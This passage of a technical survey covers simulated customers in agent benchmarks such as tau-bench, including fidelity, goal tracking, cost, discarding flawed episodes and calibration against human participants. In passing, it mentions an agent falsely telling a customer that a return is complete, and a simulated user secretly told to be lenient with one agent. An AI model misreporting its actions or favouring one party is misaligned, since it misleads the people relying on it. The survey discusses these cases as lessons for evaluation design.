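The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the user simulator, a difference of 15.2 points, which is as large as many gaps between competing agents. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range halves to 7.6 points. Each simulator also ran each task only once, so small differences, such as the one between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, may be noise.

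The simulated customer broke at least one rule in 24.4 percent of the episodes that the agent passed. Roughly two-thirds of these episodes were in telecom, judging by the rates for each domain.

The most common failure was early disclosure, with 480 cases. One simulated telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," despite the guideline to hold details back. Jain and Sandhu compared episodes with and without such failures for the same simulator and domain. With early disclosure, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, but the median difference was an increase of 3.3 points, so there was no consistent effect. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer, at 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

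When the customer disclosed too much early on, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful episodes. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for most of this information anyway, which may be why its reward hardly changed. A weaker agent that forgets to ask could gain more. If developers train on these episodes, even a strong agent earns full reward without practicing the questions it would have to ask a real customer.

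Developers can't tell from the reward which simulator is faithful. In telecom, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated user, but the simulators' fidelity was 0.474 and 0.737, respectively.

The fidelity scores are uncertain too. Because the same model wrote and graded the criteria, it could misread an instruction the same way both times. The human audit was small. One author read ten tasks in full and reviewed 50 more criteria or verdicts.

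Jain and Sandhu mechanically compared the simulated customer's tool calls with the actions in the answer key for 658 telecom episodes. The customer had missed an action in 54 episodes, but in 23 of those it had still passed every criterion. The customer may not be at fault in some of these 23, since it is supposed to act only when asked and the agent may never have asked. But in 20 of them, the customer had passed a criterion directly related to the missing action, so the judge probably overlooked real errors. Counting the missed actions would change the simulators' telecom fidelity by 0.9 to 7.0 points but would not change their ranking.

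### Why the two studies disagree about telecom

Barres and colleagues found that simulated customers were most reliable in the telecom domain, but Jain and Sandhu found them least reliable there, with an average fidelity of about 0.55, compared with 0.78 in airline and 0.82 in retail and banking.

The studies counted different things. Early disclosure was the main failure in UserProxyBench, but Barres and colleagues don't list it as an error type in any domain. Their annotators had the guidelines that forbid it, but may have treated mild cases as normal conversation. In the paper's telecom transcript, the agent asks for one of several identifiers, such as a phone number, and John gives both his phone number and his name. Most people wouldn't call that an error, but it might count as one under a strict rule against volunteering information.

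Much of the telecom problem was also specific to particular simulator models. GPT-4.1 mini, the model most closely related to the GPT-4.1 customer in the earlier study, was about as faithful in telecom (0.737) as in airline (0.740). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.840 in airline to 0.474 in telecom, and Qwen3.6-35B fell from 0.680 to 0.254.

People judged the conversations in one study and a language model judged them in the other, using the all-or-nothing score. The number of criteria doesn't explain the low telecom result, since every domain had between 5.6 and 5.9 criteria per task.

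Both results can be true, because telecom customers may rarely block the agent but often make its job a little easier. In UserProxyBench, customers broke a rule in about 45 percent of telecom episodes, and the agent passed nearly nine in ten of those. Banking shows a milder form of this pattern. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which introduced the banking tasks, two annotators found critical customer errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, while banking fidelity in UserProxyBench ranged from 0.753 to 0.885.

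### Keeping track of the customer's goal

A simulator that works only from its script and the conversation so far must work out at every turn what it has already asked for. Mehri and colleagues keep a separate record called the user goal state. A language model splits the script into parts and gives each a status, which it updates after every turn. For Ivan Hernandez, the customer who wants to cancel an air purifier, one part would be asking to cancel and another would be staying polite and brief. If Ivan asks and the agent refuses, the request is marked "attempted", so the refusal doesn't count as the simulator's failure.

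The simplest way to use this record is to show it to the simulator before each reply, which Mehri and colleagues call steering. They also fine-tuned small models on conversations that a larger model produced with steering, then trained those small models further by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the goal state. This table gives the average success rate over five kinds of instruction, including objectives, preferences and rules of behavior.

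| Simulator and domain | Plain | Steering | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 82.7% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 82.8% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retail | 82.0% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 83.2% |

The gains were large in airline and small in retail, although the training data included retail tasks and no airline tasks. The averages also hide that, after all the training, the Llama model followed its rules of behavior, such as revealing little about itself, only 47.4 percent of the time in retail. Behavior is also the hardest category to measure. People agreed with the automatic tracker on 85.7 percent of all statuses but only 72.7 percent of those for behavior. Because the same tracking method supplied the training rewards and the final scores, some of the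 improvement may reflect the tracker's biases.

A record can also make a simulator worse. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, wrote 500 travel-booking scripts in which the customer has to try options in a fixed order, such as Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. A scripted environment determined which attempts succeeded, so nearly every departure from the expected sequence was the customer's. With Qwen3 235B as the customer, they compared several ways of keeping it on track:

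| What the simulator gets or writes at each turn | Scripts followed exactly |
|---|---|
| The script once, at the start | 72.6% |
| The script again at every turn | 64.2% |
| A free-text summary of progress | 80.0% |
| A structured list of options tried and remaining | 35.0% |
| A structured record with outcomes and reasoning about the next step | 93.2% |

The structured list failed because it didn't record whether the last attempt had worked. In about half the episodes, the customer booked a taxi and then went on asking for the remaining car models. The full record fixed this for large models but reduced the success rate of the smaller Qwen3 32B from 25.2 to 16.8 percent.

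Teja and colleagues also found that the level of detail in the agent's replies affects how often the simulator follows its script. The plain simulator followed 62.8 percent of scripts when the agent's replies only named the task and whether it had succeeded. The figure rose to 92.8 percent when the agent repeated the details of each attempt, because the agent's messages then contained the simulator's own history. A benchmark could therefore penalize a terse agent for the simulator's errors. With the full record, the difference almost disappeared, and the simulator followed 96.0 percent of scripts with terse replies and 94.2 percent with detailed ones.

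*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records the simulated customer's concerns in a stack, with the current one on top. The model can change the stack only through a few fixed operations, and a separate step writes the reply. If the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and the agent asks for her postal code, the simulator puts "give postal code" on top of "return the bottle", answers, and removes the postal code item. The return is then on top again, so Mei is less likely to forget it.

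With Qwen3 235B as the retail customer, this raised a composite fidelity score from 73.1 to 91.3 percent. Across the models tested, the rate of broken constraints fell from 44.8 to 21.7 percent, but these remained the largest problem by a clear margin. In the same tests, Mehri and colleagues' goal tracking did worse than the plain simulator with four of six models in retail. Zheng and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, so I would treat this result with some caution, but it fits Teja and colleagues' evidence that the design of the record matters a great deal.

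A more faithful customer doesn't always raise the agent's score. With Qwen3 235B as both customer and agent, the stack raised the agent's success rate in retail from 50.4 to 64.4 percent but lowered it in airline from 47.2 to 42.4 percent. This may be because the plain customer often hindered the agent in retail but gave up on forbidden requests too easily in airline. Among successful episodes, 33.6 percent included a customer violation with the stack, compared with 48.1 to 60.6 percent with the other simulators.

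### Checking replies before the agent sees them

Another remedy is to have a model check each of the simulated user's draft replies and request a new one if the draft breaks the instructions. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that can question a simulated user, uses this method. Human reviewers found no faults in 97.5 percent of its dialogues with revision, compared with 82.5 percent without.

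The results for customer service are much weaker. In Zheng and colleagues' retail tests, adding a verifier changed the fidelity score by between −1.8 and +3.7 points, depending on the model. Asking the simulator to reflect on its draft lowered the score for all six models. A checker that has to track a long script may miss the same conditions that the simulator misses.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search medical records, checks the simulated user both during and after the conversation. If the verifier rejects one of the simulated user's replies, another model explains the problem and writes a revision, which the verifier checks again. If a second check of the whole conversation finds an error by the simulated user, the episode runs again with a description of that error in the verifier's instructions. This description should help most with errors that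 recur on the same task.

A simulated user's error rate per reply, like a judge's error rate per criterion, can look deceptively low. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual review found 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3 percent. At that rate, with ten replies per conversation and independent errors, about 12 percent of conversations would contain at least one wrong reply.

### Choosing a simulator by error rate and cost

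Developers can also test several models as the simulated customer and keep the one that makes the fewest damaging mistakes. *J-tau* compared three open models that could run on eight GPUs, pairing each with three agents. GPT-5.6 Sol judged every customer message and marked errors that affected the result as critical.

| Simulator | Episodes with any error | Episodes with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
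| GLM-5.2 | 53.7–62.8% | 18.3–23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.6–77.6% | 34.3–50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.3–83.6% | 41.7–52.3% |

GLM-5.2 was the best simulated customer for all three agents, including agents from another developer, and its error rates were not lower when the agent was also GLM-5.2. Testing with several agents is useful because a simulator might perform well only when it talks to its own model. Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3-235B, one of the two weaker choices, as the customer on its public leaderboard.

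Even the best available simulator caused many failures. When GLM-5.2 played both roles in the Japanese retail tasks, another model attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. Most of the customer's errors involved ending the conversation too early. The rule for when to stop appears only in the general guidelines, which *J-tau* had translated into Japanese. Using an English version of the guidelines, with an instruction to converse in Japanese, reduced the number of failures attributed to the customer to 12. Developers who translate a benchmark should test the guidelines as carefully as the tasks.

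Cost also matters when choosing a simulator. When Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both roles, the agent cost $0.086 per task and the customer $0.059. Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity and choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches it. At their August 2026 prices, the cheapest choice is GPT-4.1 mini for a minimum of 0.75, Gemma 31B for 0.84, and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 0.86. This rule would always exclude Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs more than Gemma 31B and is less faithful.

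Simulating the customer for a single run of all 375 tasks costs about $7 with Gemma 31B and $21 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so there is little reason to accept a worse simulator to save money. Cost matters more in training, where each pass through the data, with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, costs about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini. A small model trained as the simulator makes each conversation cheap. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use their stack, which raised its retail fidelity from 50.3 to 85.8 percent, above the 73.1 percent of the plain 235-billion-parameter model.

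However, a single fidelity threshold can select the wrong model because it counts harmless and harmful errors equally. When Jain and Sandhu left out the early-disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. A benchmark that reports only success rates should select a model based on critical errors. For training, early disclosure deserves more weight because it changes what the agent practices.

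Developers should use the same simulator for every agent they compare. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results can't show whether a new simulator would change a ranking. An older paper, *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues, 2024), switched three versions of one small agent to a different type of simulated customer. All their scores fell, but their order stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring, though three closely related agents provide only limited evidence.

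### Discarding flawed episodes

Some critical errors will get through. A developer should discard an episode if the customer's error changed what the agent could achieve or what it had to do to pass. Ending the conversation before a required change is made or inventing an order number meets that standard, but giving a phone number a turn early usually doesn't. Discarding every episode with a violation would remove about three-quarters of the telecom episodes with Qwen3.6-35B as the customer, most of them for reasons that hardly affect the score.

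The developer has to apply the same standard to passes and failures. Suppose the customer makes a serious error in 20 of 100 episodes. The agent passes 10 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80.

| Which episodes count | Passes | Episodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| All except flawed failures | 70 | 90 | 78% |
| Clean episodes only | 60 | 80 | 75% |

Reviewing failures alone takes less work, but it can only raise the score. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), removing failures attributed to the simulated customer or the environment raised the success rate on τ²-bench from 22 to 70 percent with one simulator. The adjusted figure is fairer to the agent, but it still includes any successes that the customer made too easy.

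Discarding flawed episodes can leave an easier set of tasks, even if the rule treats passes and failures alike. In Teja and colleagues' tests, simulated customers made more mistakes as the scripts got longer, so discarding flawed episodes would remove long tasks more often than short ones. Running the flawed episodes again, as *EVA-Bench* does, keeps those tasks in the benchmark. The developer can also calculate the success rate for each task before averaging, so that a task with two usable episodes counts as much as one with four. If the customer makes mistakes in every episode of a task, neither step helps, and the benchmark should list that task as having no valid result.

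A mistake by the agent is never a reason to discard an episode. The original benchmark code treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and discarded the episode if the fault persisted. *J-tau* shows that this favored models that often produced such faults. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline episodes with an empty reply but still scored 93.3 percent. When these episodes counted as failures, its score was 28.7 percent. *J-tau* now discards an episode for such a fault only if the model simulating the customer produced it.

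Faults can be harder to attribute when one side provokes the other. If an agent wrongly tells Mei that her return is complete and she ends the conversation, the agent is at fault and the episode should count as a failure. If she ends it while the agent is still waiting for her confirmation, the episode should be discarded and run again. The reviewer should decide who is at fault without seeing the score. The developer should also publish the number of discarded episodes for each agent, because an agent with many more than the other agents may be causing some of the customer's errors.

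## Comparing simulated users with people

A simulated customer with high instruction fidelity can still behave nothing like a person. Human realism is how closely a simulated user resembles real people, both in its behavior and in how often the agent succeeds with it. A score meant to predict results with real customers depends on human realism, which can't be measured without real people.

The usual test runs the same agent with people and with the simulator, using the same task instructions and reward function, so that only the user differs. If the agent succeeds more often with the simulator than with people, by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the user. Two research groups ran this test on τ-bench and published the results in 2026.

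### The calibration error

Average success rates can hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, therefore sorted tasks into difficulty levels and compared people with the simulator at each level:

calibration error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + w₂ × |h₂ − s₂| + … + w_M × |h_M − s_M|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, wᵢ is the share of human episodes at that level, and M is the number of levels. An error of 0 means that the two success rates match at every level.

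Two of their levels, with US participants, show how the formula works. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. At the fourth of six levels, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator and 39.0 percent with people. With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is

0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 points.

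The averages, 30.0 and 34.9 percent, differ by only 4.9 points because the simulator's results were too low at one level and too high at the other.

### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three at each level, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks in a chat window, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names from the instructions, along with moods and traits such as "detail-oriented", so that participants didn't have to act them out. They also gave each customer an opening line with an email address.

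The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with US participants and 50.0 percent of the time with the simulator on the same tasks. The simulator average was 50.0 percent because equal numbers of tasks were chosen at simulator success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

In a separate test, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent, used all 115 retail tasks, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly 9 points is large, but each figure averages only three runs, and the two Claude results each had a standard deviation above 3 points. They acknowledge that Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen τ-bench tasks in training.

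Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* reports a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulators, compared with about 4 for the four models here.

### How much of the error is chance

The difficulty levels came from only five simulated runs per task, and the same runs served as the simulator's result, which makes the simulator look worse than it is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the task will be placed in the 0 percent level. If its true rate with people is also 20 percent, it will succeed with them about 20 percent of the time, and the simulator will appear to underestimate it.

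This is regression to the mean, and its size depends on the true difficulty of the tasks. Suppose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Tasks with no successes in five runs then have an average true rate of 14 percent, and tasks with five successes average 86 percent. Even a perfect simulator would have an expected calibration error of about 8.6 points, before counting the noise from having only three tasks per level. The effect is smaller if most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible.

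Under the same assumption, chance could account for nearly half of the 30.8-point gap at the hardest level. It would explain little of the gap at the fourth level, where the 60 percent should fall only to about 57 if the simulator were perfect, but fell to 39. So the simulator probably misjudges some tasks, but the 15.1-point figure overstates the error.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Seshadri and colleagues added an instruction to limit polite phrases, found that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, and concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to prompting. But if success rates are evenly spread, running the same simulator five more times would also move about 11 of the 18 tasks.

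Researchers can avoid most of this by using one set of simulated runs to assign the levels and a fresh set for the comparison. They should also report the calibration error between two groups of people, because the formula adds up absolute gaps, so random noise alone can push the result above zero.

### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues divided the US participants, based on self-reports, into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent did considerably worse with the second group.

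| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

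The 11-point gap between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest African American group had only 22 members, so its result is less certain than the others.

The agent took the right action with wrong details in 39.0 percent of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2 percent in the other group. Message length and the number of turns were almost the same in both groups. Because race and dialect always went together, the study can't establish the cause of the difference, including whether the wording itself caused the errors.

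A benchmark with one standard simulator can't reveal a gap like this. The simulator's average happened to be close to the result for Standard American English speakers and about 11 points too high for the other group. Specifying where the simulated user is from doesn't reliably help. With an Indian name and Mumbai in the prompt, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but with a Kenyan name and Nairobi, the error for Kenyan participants rose by 8.6 points. The researchers also recomputed the difficulty levels each time, so much of both changes may be noise.

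### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used all 165 airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. Its 451 participants, all US residents, produced three conversations per task with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

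The simulated customers wrote differently from people. The table compares human messages with those of GPT-4o, which many early τ-bench experiments used as the customer.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

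In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and postal code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while the simulator, GPT-4o, wrote full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, and the simulator needed three. When the agent made a mistake in an airline task, the person answered "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulator apologized.

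These differences seem to make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people and scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 14. But 77.8 percent is the highest of 31 results, and a typical simulator inflated the score by less.

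Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behavior, success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Newer and more capable models were not consistently better. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older GPT-3.5-turbo.

However, a simulator can score low on the index and still be well calibrated. The calibration error between two groups of people was 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, although its index was only 60.3 because it wrote so unlike a person. GPT-5.1 seemed much more human, but its calibration error was 17.2. Zhou and colleagues assigned difficulty levels using the average over all the simulators, so regression to the mean should affect these numbers much less. A developer who only wants to predict success rates might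 therefore prefer a simulator that writes less naturally but is better calibrated.

### Asking the simulator to act more human

One possible fix is to describe human behavior in the simulator's prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people. Expressions of emotion became rarer, even though the prompt included an instruction to show frustration. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

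That comparison used only one prompt and one model. *CUEing User Simulators* provides broader evidence because it reused 483 of the same human conversations to test several ways of giving a simulator a personality. The agent succeeded in 61 percent of those conversations. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from that figure.

| Model playing the customer | Plain prompt | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
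|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

PPol searches for personas that make a simulator's behavior look human. RealUserSim extracts profiles from real conversations, and CUE, the paper's own method, turns a learned representation of a person's style into written instructions. With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol did best on both measures of natural behavior but more than doubled the error in the success rate. Only CUE with Gemini clearly beat the plain prompt.

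One plausible explanation is that playing a character makes it harder for the model to keep track of the task. A simulator playing a vague or annoyed user may also miss a condition in its script, which makes the agent fail for reasons unrelated to how people talk.

### When the customer and the reward function disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task, then compared the answers with τ-bench's binary reward. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the reward-0 episodes successful and 33 percent of the reward-1 episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to call an episode successful when its reward was 0 as when it was 1.

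Customers can't see the database or the policy, so 70.6 percent should not be read as the reward function's rate of false fails. If an agent tells Mei Davis that it has returned her water bottle but never calls the tool, she will leave satisfied, and the reward of 0 is correct. An agent that grants a forbidden refund will also please the customer. But some of these episodes surely involved good work that the answer key didn't allow for, and only someone who reads the transcript, the records and the policy together can tell the false fails from the correct ones.

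The 33 percent also overstates the disagreement if it includes cases where policy prevented the task and the agent clearly explained the problem. The survey had a separate answer for such cases. A reward of 1 is usually the right score for a proper refusal, and 81 percent of these cases received it.

The reward doesn't measure customer satisfaction. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were nearly identical for the two rewards. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is unrelated to the quality people perceive. That is a fair criticism of using a τ-bench score to measure good service, though the reward function was only meant to check the records and a few required facts.

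Simulated customers can't fill this gap by answering the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale 2 points wide, and also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that ratings from simulators trained for the purpose correlated better with human ratings than those from prompted simulators. That test used 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing.

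### Where the studies agree and clash

Both studies found that simulated customers were about two to three times as likely as people to use polite phrases, and that agents did somewhat worse with people on average. Zhou and colleagues call simulators too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues counted 13.4 words per message for GPT-4o and between 11 and 15 for each group of people. These findings can both be right if people mix two-word answers with long explanations and GPT-4o always writes a sentence or two.

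Two studies disagree on how much the user's share of the blame for failures differs between people and simulators. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with a simulator. They blamed the user in 62.2 percent of the human conversations and 40.0 percent of the simulated ones, and the agent in 24.5 percent and 48.9 percent, respectively. *CUEing User Simulators*, which used a language model to assign blame, found that the user's share differed by only 8 to 14 points between people and plain simulators. The two studies used different agents, tasks and judges, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

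### People playing a part

The most serious objection to both studies is probably that the participants were not real customers. A real customer who wants to return a water bottle already knows what she wants, but a participant has to read a paragraph about a stranger's wishes, remember its conditions, and apply them in the right order. If the participant overlooks the line about saving the most money, the episode scores 0, although a real customer could never misread her own preference. The 62.2 percent of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to users must include many such mistakes.

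The success rate with participants may differ from the rate a shop would see. It could be too low because participants make mistakes with the script, or too high because they are paid to stay until the end, while real customers leave when they get annoyed.

Screening may also affect the human baseline. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove participants who didn't play their part properly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that an author had accepted. If the rejected participants were mostly the confusing ones, those who remained were easier for the agent to deal with than ordinary people would be.

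Some of the tasks were faulty too. Giving people and simulators the same tasks doesn't fully solve this, because a fault can affect the two groups differently. For example, when a script gives no reason for cancelling an order, people's answers may vary more than a simulator's. The τ-bench instructions may also suit language models better than people, since Yao and colleagues refined them using simulated conversations.

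Finally, each study had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users. Inflated scores matter little for comparing agents if the simulator adds the same 10 points to every agent's score, but they matter a lot if its extra politeness helps a weak agent more than a strong one. Neither study can show which is the case, and *CUEing User Simulators* says the question is still open.

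### Simulators trained on human messages

Instead of prompting a model to act as a user, researchers can train one on text that people wrote. UserLM, for example, was trained on the user's side of real chatbot conversations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants performed substantially worse with UserLM, and takes this as evidence that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses.

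The τ-bench results suggest that a low score with a trained simulator may only mean that the simulator is bad at following a long script. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM and three other specialized models, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and its messages averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, compared with 2.6 for people.

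These simulators look more useful for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One copy was trained against a language model told to play a user, and another against the same language model after it had been trained on human messages. 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

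People preferred the assistant that had practiced with the role-playing model to the untrained original 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practiced with the model trained on human messages to the original 58.1 percent of the time. In an automated test, using a larger model to simulate the user made a significant difference only when that model was trained on human messages.

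It is unclear how far this applies to customer service. The gains in the automated test were largest in creative writing and close to zero in math and coding, where there is usually one right answer. τ-bench tasks also have one right answer, and Suh and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### Comparisons outside customer service

The gap between simulated users and people seems to depend on what the user has to contribute. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot that asks which object it should fetch. People answered in 4.3 words on average and the simulated user in 30.2, yet the robot succeeded on 27 of 50 tasks with people and 29 with the simulator. A short answer is often enough to identify an object, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a 10-point difference in success rate. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) studied a cooking assistant. Its simulated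 users wrote messages about as long as people's but spoke to the assistant much more often.

People's choices are harder to reproduce. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated copy of each person. The copies were good at matching whether the person bought anything, but chose the same product only about 2 percent of the time. Measured agreement would therefore be close if the reward function checked only for a purchase, but almost absent if it checked the item number.

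A randomized medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with people. The models did well when given the full case. People who used them were no better than a control group at judging how urgent a case was, and worse at naming the relevant conditions. Users left out information and often failed to pick the right answer from the options the model gave them.

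*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about rankings. The researchers used 351 real sessions in which people built web apps, games and other things with an AI agent. Because these people were working on their own projects, the role-playing objection doesn't apply. Six simulators replayed the sessions with nine agents. A language model classified each reaction as, for example, an acceptance or a correction, and the researchers ranked the agents by these reactions. They compared the result with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

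Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator scored 0.67, so if there were no ties, it put 30 pairs in the same order as people and 6 in the opposite order. The simulator that best matched people's overall behavior scored 0.44, which means 26 pairs were in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, again assuming no ties.

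Their examples suggest why a simulator might rank agents in the wrong order. One person asked for a channel name, description, logo and banner. Two agents attempted the task. One produced the image files, while the other gave only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also told a simulated user to be lenient with one chosen agent. Four existing methods for judging simulators, including one based on the behavioral measures from the 451-person study, failed to detect the favoritism, so measures of realism can't replace checking how a simulator ranks agents.

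### A small human check of the ranking

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain. The developer should report whether the ranking holds. Suppose a developer wants to know whether agent A is really better than agent B, after a simulator has given A a 10-point lead. A workable design has these steps:

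1. Choose 50 tasks without known faults, covering every domain and a range of difficulty. Use old simulated runs to judge the difficulty and new ones for the comparison.
2. Have four people attempt each task with A and four others attempt it with B, for 400 conversations in total. Nobody should get the same task twice or know which agent they are talking to.
3. Keep the instructions on screen throughout. Afterward, ask one question about what the customer wanted, to catch people who misread the script.
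4. Score every episode with the benchmark's own reward function. Decide in advance when a user's mistake disqualifies an episode, and apply that rule to people and simulators alike.
5. Calculate A's lead with people and its margin of error, and publish both next to the lead with the simulator.

If each person does four tasks, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, this takes 100 people about 40 minutes each. At $15 an hour, their pay totals about $1,000. The developer should recruit from the groups the agent will serve, although 100 people are too few to compare those groups with each other.

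With 200 conversations per agent and success rates around 65 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Using the same tasks for both agents may reduce it a little, while having each person do several tasks may increase it. The developer can then draw one of these conclusions:

| A's lead with people | 95% interval | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 3 to 21 | People confirm the order. |
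| 2 points | −7 to 11 | The check is inconclusive. The simulator's 10-point lead could be right, or there could be no lead at all. |
| −11 points | −20 to −2 | The order reverses, so the simulator's ranking of these agents is unreliable. |

The check can't determine which of two agents with similar scores is better. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 conversations per agent, so a developer with a small budget should test a few pairs of agents whose leaderboard scores are far apart. Including an agent known to be much weaker also helps. If people don't rank that agent last, the developer should look for a fault in the instructions or the chat interface before blaming the simulator.

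## Building an environment that gives repeatable results

An agent's environment is everything it can act on, such as a shop's database, a customer's phone or a website. The environment is dynamic if the agent, the user or the passage of time changes its state during an episode. Developers can't fix every step of such an episode in advance, but they can make sure that the same actions always have the same effects, no matter who runs the test or when. Benchmarks that failed to do this show which features an environment needs.

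### State, resets and answer keys

Deterministic code should hold the environment's state and make every change to it, as it does in τ-bench's shop. In Chuang and colleagues' test, language models simulated the tools and sometimes made up facts.

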